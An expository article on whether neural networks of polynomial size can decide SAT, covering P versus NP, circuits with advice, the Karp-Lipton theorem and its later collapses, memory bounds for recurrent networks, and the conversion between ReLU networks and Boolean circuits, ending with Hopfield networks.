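# Can a neural network of polynomial size decide SAT? Why the answer is believed to be no

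## The question, and what SAT, polynomial size and fixed architecture mean

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. It is the standard hard problem of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires. A neural network is a system of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs a function of that sum. Training sets the weights. The question is whether such a network can give the right answer for every formula if its size grows only as a polynomial in the formula's length. Almost all complexity theorists think it cannot, but nobody has proved this.

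The answer depends on what "a network" means. A network with fixed, finite memory that reads the formula once from left to right cannot decide SAT, and the proof is short. If one set of weights may run for many steps with ample scratch space, the question is equivalent to P versus NP. If the weights may grow with the formula, proving that the answer is no requires a stronger theorem than P ≠ NP.

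### SAT, P and NP

Take the formula

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3).

Each bracket is a clause, which joins literals by "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. If x1 is true, the second clause forces x3 to be true, and the third then forces x2 to be false. If x1 is false, the first clause forces x2 to be true, and the third then forces x3 to be false. So two of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula. The first makes x1 and x3 true and x2 false, and the second makes x2 true and x1 and x3 false. Adding the clause (not x1 or x2 or not x3) would rule out the first, and adding (x1 or not x2 or x3) would rule out the second, leaving a five-clause formula with no satisfying assignment.

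Trying every assignment always determines whether a formula is satisfiable, but a formula with n variables has 2^n assignments. For 300 variables, that is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Complexity theorists draw the line between fast and slow at polynomial time. *The P versus NP Problem* (Stephen Cook, 2022), the official statement of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem, defines the running time T(n) of a program as the largest number of steps it takes on any input of length n. The program runs in polynomial time if there is a fixed k such that T(n) is at most n^k + k for every n. The class P contains the yes/no problems that such a program can solve. The line is crude, since a program that takes n^100 steps counts as fast even though, as Cook remarks, nobody could run it on an input of length 10. But the line hardly depends on the type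 of computer, because a Turing machine, the textbook model with a finite program and an unlimited tape, can generally simulate more efficient models by at most squaring or cubing the time.

NP is the class of yes/no problems whose yes-answers have short certificates, meaning strings of polynomial length that a polynomial-time program can check. For SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment, which the program checks by substituting the values into each clause. Theorists doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has a short certificate of unsatisfiability. For example, the obvious way to confirm that the five-clause formula is unsatisfiable is to go through all eight assignments. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that solves the problem can ignore the certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are equal.

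SAT is central to the study of NP because every NP problem can be translated into it in polynomial time. This is the Cook-Levin theorem, which Cook proved in 1971 and Leonid Levin reached independently. Cook's *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* turns the run of a machine into a formula. In the version given here, the machine checks a certificate for some NP problem within T steps. (Cook's original machines could choose between several moves; a certificate is a record of the choices.) The formula has a variable for each statement of the form "tape square s holds symbol i at step t", "the head is on square s at step t" and "the machine is in state i at step t". Its clauses require that every square holds one symbol at a time, that the head is in one place and the machine in one state, that the tape starts with the given input, that each step follows from the last by the machine's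 rules, and that the machine ends by accepting. The contents of the certificate squares are left open. Any assignment that satisfies the formula describes an accepting run, so the formula is satisfiable if and only if a valid certificate exists. The number of variables grows roughly as T squared, and a program can write the whole formula in polynomial time.

A polynomial-time program for SAT would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. Theorists call a problem NP-hard if every NP problem translates into it in this way, and NP-complete if it also lies in NP itself. Richard Karp found 20 more NP-complete problems in 1972, and he reports in *P Versus NP* that his technique has since reached thousands. None of this proves that SAT is hard, and Cook said in 1971 that he could offer only evidence, not a lower bound.

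The special case 3-SAT, with at most three literals per clause, is just as hard, because longer clauses can be split into shorter ones by adding new variables. For example, with a new variable p, (a or b or c or d) becomes (a or b or p) and (not p or c or d). But 2-SAT, with at most two literals per clause, is in P, as Cook already noted. The three-clause example above is a 2-SAT formula, and the chain of forced values that solved it works, with a little care, on every such formula.

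### What it takes to decide

Deciding SAT means answering yes or no to whether a formula is satisfiable. As Cook explains, a decider can also be used to find a satisfying assignment, with one call at the start and one more per variable. For the example formula, we first check that it is satisfiable. It stays satisfiable with x1 set to true, so we keep that value. It becomes unsatisfiable if x2 is also true, so we set x2 to false. It is then satisfiable with x3 set to true, which completes the assignment. A small network that decides SAT therefore gives a somewhat larger one that finds solutions. The difference still matters in practice, because anyone can quickly check an assignment but has to take a yes or no on trust.

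A third task is Max-SAT, the problem of making as many clauses true as possible. For the unsatisfiable five-clause formula, the maximum is four. An exact solution to Max-SAT also decides SAT, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when the maximum equals its number of clauses, but an approximate solution does not. Setting each variable by a coin flip makes a clause on three different variables true with probability 7/8, so satisfying nine tenths of the clauses is very little evidence that a network can tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

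The definition of T(n) also takes the worst input of each length. A solver that errs on one formula in a million may be useful, but it does not decide SAT in this sense. Cook allows that even if P ≠ NP, every NP problem might have a polynomial-time algorithm that works on "most" inputs. Levin later founded a theory of average-case hardness to address that possibility. Good results on a test set therefore cannot refute the belief that small networks fail on SAT, because the belief concerns all formulas, including those outside the test set.

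### Circuits and advice

Theorists usually study computation of limited size using Boolean circuits. A circuit is a loop-free diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes an output bit from n input bits, and its size is the number of nodes. To decide SAT, a circuit takes the formula as a string of bits. For 3-SAT on 100 variables, one encoding has a bit for each of the 1,293,600 possible clauses on three different variables, and sets a bit to 1 if its clause occurs in the formula. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each n.

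Without a limit on size, the question would be trivial. Arora and Barak (2007) explain in their textbook draft, *Computational Complexity*, that a circuit for any problem can store the right answer for each of the 2^n possible inputs and look it up, with a size of order n times 2^n. By counting circuits, they also show that most problems don't allow much smaller ones. For n of at least 100, almost all functions of n bits need at least 2^n/(10n) nodes. The interesting class is P/poly, which contains the problems with small circuits, meaning that for some fixed c, a circuit of size at most about n^c exists for every input length n.

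The name P/poly comes from an equivalent definition. The class contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve when it receives, along with its input, an extra string of polynomial length, called advice, which may depend only on the input's length. Given a circuit for each input length, one can use the circuit's description as the advice and have the program simulate it. Conversely, given a program with advice, one can convert the program into a circuit for each length and wire the advice in as constants. The weights of a trained network are advice in this sense, since they stay the same whichever formula comes in, and networks of polynomial size translate into circuits of polynomial size under mild conditions on their arithmetic.

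Advice differs from a certificate in the order of the quantifiers, according to Bun's lecture notes *Circuits, Non-Uniform Computation* (2023). A certificate can be chosen for a single formula but supports only a yes answer, while the same advice must work for all inputs of a given length but helps equally with yes and no answers. It therefore isn't obvious that either resource can replace the other.

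Advice is powerful enough to solve some undecidable problems. One is to decide, given a row of n ones, whether the nth machine in a list of all Turing machines outputs 1 on that input. No algorithm can do this for every n, but there is only one question of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough, and the circuit for length n just outputs that bit. P/poly therefore contains undecidable problems. Membership in the class requires only that the right bits exist, not that anyone can find them. Likewise, the existence of good weights for a neural network doesn't imply that training would reach them.

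If a single efficient program must be able to print the circuit for any given n, the extra power disappears, and the circuit families decide exactly the problems in P. Theorists call such a family uniform, because one finite description covers all lengths. A family without this condition is non-uniform.

### Three readings of "fixed architecture"

Someone who asks whether a neural network with a fixed architecture can decide SAT may have any of three things in mind.

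A recurrent network reads its input symbol by symbol and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. If the hidden state has D numbers of k bits each, the network can be in at most 2^(kD) states, which makes it a finite automaton, as *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) notes. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks of finite precision recognise the same languages as finite automata.

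Such a network cannot decide SAT, and we can calculate a formula size at which it fails. Suppose it carries 1,000 numbers of 16 bits, so that it has at most 2^16,000 states. With 127 variables a1, a2, ... and 127 variables b1, b2, ..., there are 16,129 clauses of the form (not ai or not bj). Each selection of these clauses is a formula, and there are 2^16,129 selections, more than the network has states. So two different selections must leave it in the same state. Some clause (not ai or not bj) is in one selection but not the other. Now suppose both formulas continue with the one-literal clauses (ai) and (bj). The formula that contains the clause is then unsatisfiable, while the other can be satisfied by making ai and bj true and every other variable false. Since the network reads the same continuation from the same state, it must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about a formula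 with 254 variables.

*Towards a Theory of Parameterized Streaming Algorithms* (2019) proves a general bound: for every d from 2 upwards, any algorithm that reads a formula on N variables as a stream of clauses with d literals each needs memory of order (N/d)^d bits, so it must in effect store all the clauses. *Revisiting Maximum Satisfiability and Related Problems in Data Streams* (2022) proves a similar bound that also depends on the number of clauses. Letting the network make random choices does not remove the memory limit, since the lower bound in *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) covers randomised algorithms and comes within a logarithmic factor of what a deterministic algorithm can achieve.

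So the answer here is a proved no, because the network runs out of storage. The proof doesn't rely on NP-hardness, since it uses only clauses of at most two literals, which an ordinary computer can handle in polynomial time.

Suppose instead that the weights stay the same for formulas of every size, but the network may take polynomially many steps and use working memory that grows with the formula. A language model that writes intermediate text before it answers fits this description if the text can grow with the formula. The classical proof that recurrent networks can imitate any Turing machine assumes these extra resources. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) points out that the proof relies on an unbounded number of steps and infinite precision, neither of which real networks have.

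Such a network is an ordinary algorithm if its weights have finitely many digits and its steps and memory are polynomially limited. The weights are a fixed program, and a computer can simulate the run in polynomial time, so if the network decided SAT, P would equal NP. Conversely, if P equals NP, the classical construction would turn a polynomial-time SAT program into such a network. The network therefore exists if and only if P = NP.

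**An architecture that grows with the input.** Here "architecture" means a rule for building networks with a given number of layers, each of a width polynomial in the input length n, and a new set of weights for every n. This is the non-uniform case, which is normally what is meant by asking whether a neural network of polynomial size can decide SAT. P ≠ NP alone would not imply that the answer is no. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton pointed out that P might differ from NP even if, for every length, some very short, fast program correctly decides all formulas of that length. No single general method could produce these programs, but they would exist, and a network's weights could encode them.

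Ruling this out requires proving that NP is not contained in P/poly. Because P/poly contains P, such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but nobody knows how to derive the stronger statement from P ≠ NP. The main reason to believe the stronger statement is Karp and Lipton's 1980 theorem, which shows that if SAT had polynomial-size circuits, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that extends NP, would collapse.

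### Formulas of a given size

All of these statements except the count of hidden states concern growth as n increases without bound, and they imply little about any single n. For a single length, the lookup table is a circuit of constant size. If SAT is outside P/poly, then every family of polynomial size fails at infinitely many lengths, but the first failure may occur only at a very large length. Suppose the smallest circuits for SAT had size n^(log log log n), with logarithms to base 2. No polynomial bounds that function, but it stays below n^3 until the formula is 2^256 bits long, which is more than any computer will ever store.

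Arora and Barak imagine a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that searches for a small circuit for 3-SAT with up to 100,000 variables and then puts it on a chip. A proof that NP is not in P/poly would make the project look like a poor investment, but it would not strictly rule out such a circuit. Ruling it out would require a lower bound with explicit constants for that number of variables.

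Upper bounds have the same weakness. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for k-SAT, the version of SAT with at most k literals per clause. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectures that 3-SAT on n variables takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the version attaining the paper's main bound is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

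## Advice and small circuits: the theorem of 1980 behind the belief

Even if P ≠ NP, SAT might have a short, fast program for each input length but no fast program for all lengths, a possibility that worried Karp and Lipton. In the version that Arora and Barak quote, the program for length ℓ takes ℓ² steps. Evidence against this possibility has to show that a sequence of unrelated programs would have consequences for single algorithms too. In *Karp-Lipton theorems*, Tell asks more generally whether an infinite sequence of small circuits that solves some hard problem can be used to build one efficient algorithm for some hard problem, perhaps a different one. The theorem of 1980 gives a partial yes for SAT, since small circuits would yield a single algorithm, but one that still has to guess.

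### Replacing coin flips with advice

Two years earlier, a simpler theorem had shown that advice can replace the coin flips in any randomised polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved that the coin flips can always be removed without advice while keeping the running time polynomial. Adleman (1978), in *Two Theorems on Random Polynomial Time*, proved the theorem for algorithms that err in only one direction, and Charles Bennett and John Gill extended it to algorithms that can err in both.

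Suppose that on every input of n bits, at most a third of all coin sequences lead the algorithm to a wrong answer. The bad sequences differ from input to input, so perhaps no single sequence is right for all inputs. If we run the algorithm k times with fresh coin flips and take the majority answer, the probability of error is at most (8/9)^(k/2), which falls below 2^-(n+1) after about 12(n + 1) runs.

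For each of the 2^n inputs, at most a fraction 2^-(n+1) of the long coin sequences give a wrong answer, so at least half of the sequences give the right answer on every input. With one of these sequences as the advice for length n, the algorithm no longer needs coins. If a single run uses m flips, the advice has about 12(n + 1)m bits, which is polynomial in n. *Non Uniform Computation*, a handout from a cryptography course at MIT, puts the theorem under the heading "Randomness is (provably) for free".

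A network of polynomial size therefore gains nothing essential from random choices, because a somewhat larger network can have good choices built into its weights. The theorem also means that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would put SAT in P/poly, so anyone who believes that SAT lies outside P/poly must also believe that no such algorithm exists.

### Questions with alternating quantifiers

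Karp and Lipton's theorem concerns the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts problems by how often "there exists" and "for all" alternate in their definitions. SAT asks whether there exists an assignment that makes the formula true, so it has one quantifier. A harder problem splits the variables into two groups and asks whether, for every setting of the first group, there exists a setting of the second that makes the formula true.

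For the earlier example formula, (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3), the answer is yes if the first group contains only x1. If x1 is true, making x2 false and x3 true satisfies the formula, and if x1 is false, making x2 true and x3 false does. But if the first group contains both x1 and x2, the answer is no, because setting both to false makes the first clause false. With 300 variables in the first group, the obvious method would solve a separate SAT problem for each of the 2^300 settings.

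Questions of this for-all-exists form make up the class Π2. The class Σ2 contains the exists-for-all questions, such as whether some circuit with at most s gates agrees with a given circuit on every input. In both classes, the quantified objects have polynomial length, and a polynomial-time program checks the condition that follows the quantifiers. NP is Σ1, with a single "there exists", Σ3 has three alternating quantifiers, and the hierarchy continues indefinitely. If P = NP, the whole hierarchy equals P, because a polynomial-time program can replace the innermost quantifier, then the next one, until none is left.

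### The proof

Suppose SAT has polynomial-size circuits. These circuits answer yes or no, but the proof needs circuits that output assignments. The method of fixing one variable at a time, which turns a decider into a finder, also works for circuits. On the example formula, if we try 0 (false) first for each variable, the three queries return yes, no and yes, which gives the assignment 0, 1, 0.

As a circuit, the finder is a row of three deciders, each of which receives the formula with the earlier outputs filled in. A formula with n variables takes n deciders and some wiring, so the finder still has polynomial size. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, but filling in a value may shorten the formula. The lecture slides *Circuit complexity* solve this problem by allowing formulas to contain symbols for true and false, which can take up the same space as the variables they replace.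 The finder also doesn't need to check first whether the formula is satisfiable. If it isn't, the deciders still output some bits, but substituting them into the formula shows that they don't satisfy it.

In a for-all-exists question, we must decide whether for every u there exists a v such that φ(u, v) is true. Once u is fixed, finding v is an ordinary SAT problem, so one finder circuit D can output a suitable v for every u that has one. The question therefore has the same answer as one with the quantifiers in the opposite order: does there exist a circuit D such that for every u, φ(u, D(u)) is true? In the example with x1 in the first group, D can be a tiny circuit that sets x2 to the negation of x1 and x3 to x1. Every clause then becomes "x1 or not x1", up to order, so the formula is true for both values of x1.

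If the answer to the original question is yes, a suitable D exists by assumption. If the answer is no, some u has no suitable v, so no circuit can output one. The condition φ(u, D(u)) tests the guessed circuit's output directly, so there is no need to confirm that the circuit solves SAT in general. The proof needs finders because this test requires an actual v, and without it a decision circuit that output yes on every input would go undetected.

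The argument needs the circuits to be small because a Σ2 question may ask only for an object of polynomial length. Whenever the original statement is true, some rule assigns a suitable v to each u, but written as a table, the rule takes 2^n rows if u has n bits. Small circuits for SAT guarantee that some such rule has a description of polynomial length. Arora and Barak describe a finder of size q(n) in 10q(n)² bits, which is polynomial if q is.

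The same argument applies to the higher levels. A Σ3 question has the form "does there exist an s such that for every u there exists a v?" The argument turns the for-all-exists part into exists-for-all, which leaves "there exist an s and a D such that for every u". The two neighbouring "there exists" quantifiers merge into one, so this is a Σ2 question. Repeating the step reduces any fixed number of alternating quantifiers to two, so if SAT has polynomial-size circuits, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level.

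According to the lecture notes *Karp-Lipton Theorems*, Karp and Lipton first proved a collapse only to the third level, and Michael Sipser improved it to the second. They credit him in their paper. Cai (2001), in *S_2^p ⊆ ZPP^NP*, traces the short proof above to a 1981 article by John Hopcroft and calls it the "book" proof, after Paul Erdős's imaginary book of perfect proofs.

### Stronger collapses

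Later theorists kept the assumption and looked for smaller classes to which the hierarchy would collapse. Johannes Köbler and Osamu Watanabe derived a collapse to ZPP with an NP oracle, using a main idea from Nader Bshouty and colleagues. An algorithm of this kind can flip coins and call an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any SAT question in one step. It may give up, but it never gives a wrong answer, and its expected running time is polynomial.

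The algorithm learns the circuit by elimination, starting with every circuit of the allowed size as a candidate. In each round, it draws a random sample of the candidates that fit the answers so far, takes the majority vote of their outputs, and uses the oracle to look for a formula on which the vote is wrong. The oracle can detect a wrong "no" by finding a satisfying assignment, and a wrong "yes" by finding that fixing the variables one by one fails to produce a satisfying assignment. With high probability, each mistake eliminates a constant fraction of the candidates. If the circuits have descriptions of s bits, there are at most 2^s of them, so the number of rounds grows only in proportion to s. This is in effect a training procedure for SAT circuits, but it needs a SAT oracle to find the mistakes.

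Fortnow, Pavan and Sengupta, in *Proving SAT does not have Small Circuits*, proved a related result under the opposite assumption. If SAT has no small circuits, there is a short list of satisfiable formulas such that every small circuit gets at least one of them wrong. This follows from the counting in Adleman's theorem. Finder circuits can fail only by missing an assignment that exists. If some collection of small finders had no formula on which at least half of them failed, then n finders drawn at random from it would all fail on a given satisfiable formula with probability below 2^-n. There are at most 2^n formulas of n bits, so some choice of n finders would cover them all, and together these would form a small circuit for SAT. No such circuit exists, so every collection has a formula on which at least half of its finders fail. The list is built by adding that formula, discarding the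 finders that fail on it, and repeating until none are left. In principle, a test set of polynomial size could expose an error in every network below a given size, at any length where even slightly larger circuits cannot decide SAT. The theorem gives no fast way to construct the test set.

Samik Sengupta noticed that the short proof collapses the hierarchy further than its users had realized, to a class called S2P. In S2P, two all-powerful provers compete before a polynomial-time judge. One argues for yes and the other for no, and the one who is right must have a message that beats every message from the other. For a for-all-exists question, the yes side sends a circuit and the no side sends a setting u that it thinks has no suitable v. The judge runs the circuit on u and checks whether the output is a suitable v. If the answer is yes, a correct finder circuit beats every u, and if the answer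 is no, a u without a suitable v beats every circuit. Cai proved that S2P lies inside ZPP with an NP oracle, so the simplest proof also gave the best collapse known at the time.

The yes side's circuit depends only on the length of the input. Venkatesan Chakaravarthy and Sambuddha Roy used this to shrink the class again, by requiring the winning messages to be the same for all inputs of one length (recounted in Hirsch and Volkovich, 2025, *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle*). *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse* (Hirsch and Volkovich, November 2026) proves a collapse to a class that lies inside all three of the deepest earlier ones. It uses a generator, a tester and a decoder. The generator receives only the length n and computes an advice string, with help from an oracle from well inside the hierarchy. The tester certifies the string without seeing the input, and the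 decoder, an ordinary polynomial-time program, applies the string to the input.

If SAT has small circuits, this scheme solves every problem in the hierarchy, even with a tester that accepts exactly one string per length. One step in the proof is to pick, for each length, the correct circuit that comes first in alphabetical order. Deciding whether the ith bit of that circuit is 1 is itself a problem in the hierarchy, so the scheme solves it too. Therefore, if network weights that solve SAT exist for every length, a machine with the right oracle could also compute and certify such weights.

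These collapses are useful whether or not SAT has small circuits. Ravi Kannan proved in 1982 that, for every k, Σ2 contains a problem that circuits of size n^k cannot solve. Lipton (2010) explains the argument in *A Problem With Proving Problems Are Hard*. Kannan first constructs such a problem in Σ4. If SAT has polynomial-size circuits, the hierarchy collapses and the problem is already in Σ2. If it doesn't, SAT itself is such a problem, and it is in Σ2 because Σ2 contains NP. The theorem holds either way, but the proof doesn't show which case is true. It also falls well short of showing that some problem in NP lies outside P/poly, since the hard problem is in Σ2 and may change with k.

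Arora and Barak attribute a companion theorem to Albert Meyer: if EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, has polynomial-size circuits, then EXP = Σ2. If P = NP also held, Σ2 would equal P, so EXP would equal P, which is provably false. So if P = NP, some problems in EXP have no polynomial-size circuits. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would therefore imply a kind of circuit lower bound that nobody has proved directly.

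### Why a collapse counts as evidence

A collapse can be pictured in terms of games. Answering a question with alternating quantifiers means deciding whether the first player can win a game with a fixed number of rounds, that is, whether there is a move such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on. If SAT had small circuits, then whenever the first player could win, a polynomial-size circuit could compute a winning strategy. The player could write down that circuit in advance, and testing it would take only one "for all" over the opponent's moves. Theorists find this hard to believe because a good reply seems to depend on the opponent's previous move in ways that no short description can capture in general.

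Karp and Lipton's theorem would rule out polynomial-size circuits for SAT only if someone proved that the hierarchy doesn't collapse to its second level. No one has, and such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, since P = NP collapses the hierarchy to P. The theorem therefore supports one unproved belief with another, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It gives no reason to doubt small circuits to someone who accepts P ≠ NP but has no opinion on whether Σ3 differs from Σ2. The theorem is still useful because the belief it relies on doesn't involve circuits or separate programs for separate input lengths.

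A randomised polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would have a more drastic consequence. *Favorite Theorems* (2006) lists a result by Stathis Zachos that every problem in the hierarchy would then have such an algorithm. Small circuits alone are not known to imply this, so the case against them is weaker than the case against randomised algorithms.

Complexity theorists take the belief for granted and use it to reject other assumptions. A recent example concerns witness isolation, which means adding random constraints to a satisfiable circuit until exactly one satisfying assignment is left. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani's method from the 1980s succeeds with probability of order 1/n. Holger Dell and colleagues showed that a success rate above 2/3 would put NP in P/poly. *Constant-Probability Witness Isolation Implies NP ⊆ P/poly* (Ben Daniel, 2026) shows that any fixed positive rate would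 do the same, even if the procedure is non-uniform and can read the whole circuit. Readers take this as a reason to stop looking for such a procedure. If SAT turned out to have small circuits, they would have to reconsider many such conclusions.

### Encryption

A second argument for the belief comes from cryptography and doesn't involve the hierarchy. Most modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, because nobody knows a fast classical method for recovering the primes from their product in general. Small circuits for SAT would make every such function easy to invert. Given an output y of the function f, the translation from the Cook-Levin theorem turns the statement "f(x) = y" into a formula in which the bits of x are variables. Any satisfying assignment contains an x that f maps to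 y, and a finder circuit for formulas of that length outputs such an assignment.

This works for every y that has an inverse, though an attacker would need it to work for only a fair share of them. It also needs a separate circuit for each key length, but real systems use only a few standard lengths, so a few circuits would be enough. Arora and Barak remark that their imagined chip for 3-SAT with 100,000 variables would endanger every encryption scheme that doesn't use a huge key. Factoring a 2,048-bit number this way would be beyond that chip if the formula encodes schoolbook multiplication. Multiplying two 1,024-bit numbers takes about a million one-bit products and about as many additions, so the formula has several million variables.

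Cryptographers usually require that an encryption scheme resist attackers with circuits of polynomial size. It is a theorem that if even one scheme meets this requirement, then SAT is outside P/poly. That any scheme meets it is a conjecture, and the practical evidence supports a weaker claim. Experts have attacked these schemes for decades and have broken some of them, but nobody has found a general method for inverting functions. This suggests that a polynomial-size circuit for the task is hard to find. It is much weaker evidence that no such circuit exists, because messages would stay safe even if one existed, as long as nobody could find it.

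### A world with small circuits and P ≠ NP

It may still be true that P ≠ NP and that SAT has small circuits. Then, for every input length, there would be weights that let a polynomial-size network solve SAT, but no polynomial-time program could print them, and SAT would have no polynomial-time algorithm.

A circuit can be built up from small cases, but it doubles in size with each added variable. Given a correct circuit for formulas with n variables, one can handle n + 1 by setting the extra variable to false in one copy and true in another, and answering yes if either copy does. After 100 such steps, the circuit has grown by a factor of 2^100. In this world, a small circuit that gives the same answers exists at every stage, but we lack a fast way to compress the large one into it. Even checking a proposed finder circuit is hard. It is correct if, for every formula and every assignment that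 satisfies it, the circuit also finds a satisfying assignment, which is a "for all" statement about exponentially many cases. Somebody who was handed the weights could check each yes by substituting the assignment into the formula, but would have no such check for a no.

The usual methods cannot rule this world out by strengthening Karp and Lipton's proof to derive P = NP from small circuits. Cai notes that there is an imaginary setting, in which all programs share an extra oracle, where NP has small circuits but the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse as low as polynomial time with an NP oracle. P ≠ NP in that setting, because P = NP would collapse the whole hierarchy to P. *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* concludes that no proof that remains valid when an oracle is added can push the collapse that far. Karp and Lipton's 1980 proof does remain valid when an oracle is added.

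Circuits may also be stronger than most theorists suppose. Lipton (2009), in *Is NP Too Big or P Too Small*, reports that Andrey Kolmogorov believed that every problem in P has circuits of linear size, even problems whose best programs take n^100 steps. The best general conversion known is far weaker, turning a program that runs for T steps into a circuit of size about T log T. Kolmogorov's guess doesn't contradict the theorem that more time lets programs solve more problems, because that theorem concerns single programs that handle all input lengths, and his circuits need not come from such a program. If he was right, then P ≠ NP, because P = NP would make the whole polynomial hierarchy equal P and therefore have linear-size circuits, which contradicts Kannan's theorem. But his guess should also make one less confident that SAT lacks small circuits, since it would mean that a separate circuit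 for each input length can save an enormous amount of work.

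## What networks of polynomial size can compute, from Hopfield networks to transformers

The case against small circuits for SAT also applies to small neural networks, because circuits and networks can be converted into each other with only a polynomial increase in size, provided the number of digits in the weights is limited. For networks that run for many steps, such as recurrent networks and language models that write before they answer, the running time also matters.

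### Gates as neurons and neurons as gates

Most modern networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. If x and y are bits, a unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1, so it acts as an AND gate. The expression 1 − x gives NOT, and combining it with AND gives OR. Hertrich and Sering (2021), in *ReLU Neural Networks of Polynomial Size for Exact Maximum Flow Computation*, note that ReLU networks can simulate any Boolean circuit in this way. The network needs about as many units as the circuit has gates, so every problem in P/poly has networks of polynomial size.

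For the other direction, suppose we know only the same unit's weights, 1 and 1, and its constant, −1. A circuit has to do the arithmetic in binary. The sum x + y has two binary digits. The high digit c is "x and y", and the low digit s is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. Adding −1 gives −1, 0 or 1. The result is odd when s is 0, and negative only when c and s are both 0. The unit should output 1 if the result is odd and not negative, so the circuit computes "(not s) and (c or s)". Since c and s are never both 1, this equals c, which is the AND gate we started with. The mechanical translation uses seven gates when one would be enough, but a constant factor doesn't matter here.

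A larger unit multiplies many incoming numbers by fixed weights and adds the results. Ordinary binary arithmetic does this with a number of gates polynomial in the number of digits, so the translation works unless the numbers grow too long as they pass through the layers. *Deep Neural Networks* (He and Papakonstantinou, 2022) shows that they don't. If the whole network takes T bits to write down, no weight exceeds 2^T, and each layer can increase the largest value by a factor of at most T × 2^T. There are at most T layers, so the largest value has at most about T² binary digits. The denominators stay short too, because the denominator of any value divides the product of all the denominators in the weights. SAT therefore has networks of polynomial size, counting both units and digits, exactly when it is in P/poly.

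This bound holds because a ReLU network multiplies its values only by fixed weights. If it could multiply two computed values, it could square a number repeatedly. Each squaring doubles the number of digits, so 300 squarings would produce a number with about 2^300 digits. An imaginary machine that performs each arithmetic operation on such numbers in one step can solve, in polynomial time, every problem that a Turing machine can solve with polynomial memory, including SAT.

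### Why the digits of the weights count

Many theoretical papers measure a network by its number of units and let the weights be any real numbers. He and Papakonstantinou show that this makes networks look far too powerful. With weights of unlimited length, about 2^(n/2) units can compute any function of n bits, even if each unit has only a few inputs. By comparison, most such functions need Boolean circuits with about 2^n/n gates.

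For n = 20, their network contains 1,024 constants, each with 1,024 binary digits. The digits of a constant are the function's values for one setting of the first ten input bits. The network compares those ten bits with every number from 0 to 1,023 and selects the matching constant. It then reads the constant's digits in order, starting with the most significant. If the constant is at least 2^1,023, the first digit is 1, and the network subtracts 2^1,023 before reading the next digit. It outputs the digit whose position matches the last ten input bits.

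A few thousand units can thus compute the same function as a table with 1,048,576 entries, but the network still stores the whole table, as 1,024 constants of 1,024 digits each. He and Papakonstantinou propose counting the bits in the weights as part of a network's size, and they prove that under this definition some functions again need size above 2^(n−1)/n. Real networks store each weight in 32 bits or fewer, so they cannot pack a table into long constants this way.

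### Hopfield networks and certificates

In the 1980s, researchers hoped to solve hard optimisation problems with Hopfield networks, which have no separate input and output layers. Each unit has the value 1 or −1, and the weight between two units is the same in both directions. At each step, one unit takes the value 1 if the weighted sum of the other units reaches its threshold, and −1 otherwise. John Hopfield showed that, in the sign convention used here, these steps never lower a quantity called the energy, so the network eventually reaches a stable state, which further steps don't change. To solve a problem, researchers chose the weights so that better solutions had higher energy, then let the network settle.

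The network may settle at a local maximum, where no single change raises the energy although a better state exists elsewhere. Bruck and Goodman (1988), in *On the Power of Neural Networks for Solving Hard Problems*, asked whether a cleverer design could avoid this. They considered a polynomial-time program that reads a problem instance, such as a formula, and prints the weights and thresholds of a polynomial-size network whose local maxima all correspond to optimal solutions of the instance. They proved that if such a program exists for any NP-hard problem, then NP = coNP, where coNP is the class of problems whose no-answers have short certificates. The theorem holds no matter how long the network takes to settle.

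A stable state of a formula's network would serve as a certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable. To check it, we run the program that prints the network, confirm that no unit would change, and read the answer off the state, all in polynomial time. Every network of this kind has a stable state, so every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate, which theorists doubt. The network might need exponentially many steps to find the state, but a certificate only has to be short and easy to check.

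The conclusion is NP = coNP rather than P = NP because the network may take any amount of time to settle. If the weights were integers of polynomial magnitude, the energy could rise only polynomially many times, so a computer could simulate the whole run in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Exponentially long runs require weights with many digits.

The theorem also depends on having a program print the network. If any network were allowed for each formula, the claim would fail, because every formula has a tiny network that always settles on the right answer. The theorem does have a non-uniform version, much like Karp and Lipton's, in which the program may use advice for each input length. If such a program existed, the advice and the stable state together would certify that a formula is unsatisfiable, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level by a theorem Chee Yap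 proved in 1983.

Bruck and Goodman show that P = NP itself would follow if a network of polynomial size could guarantee approximate solutions to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The guarantee need only be that every stable state is within some fixed percentage of the optimum. Their proof uses a related NP-complete problem, which gives a map of roads and a path that visits every city once, and asks whether a round trip can do the same. They build the network so that the given path is a stable state only if the answer is no. Because the path is part of the input, nobody has to search for a stable state, and checking whether the path is one takes polynomial time.

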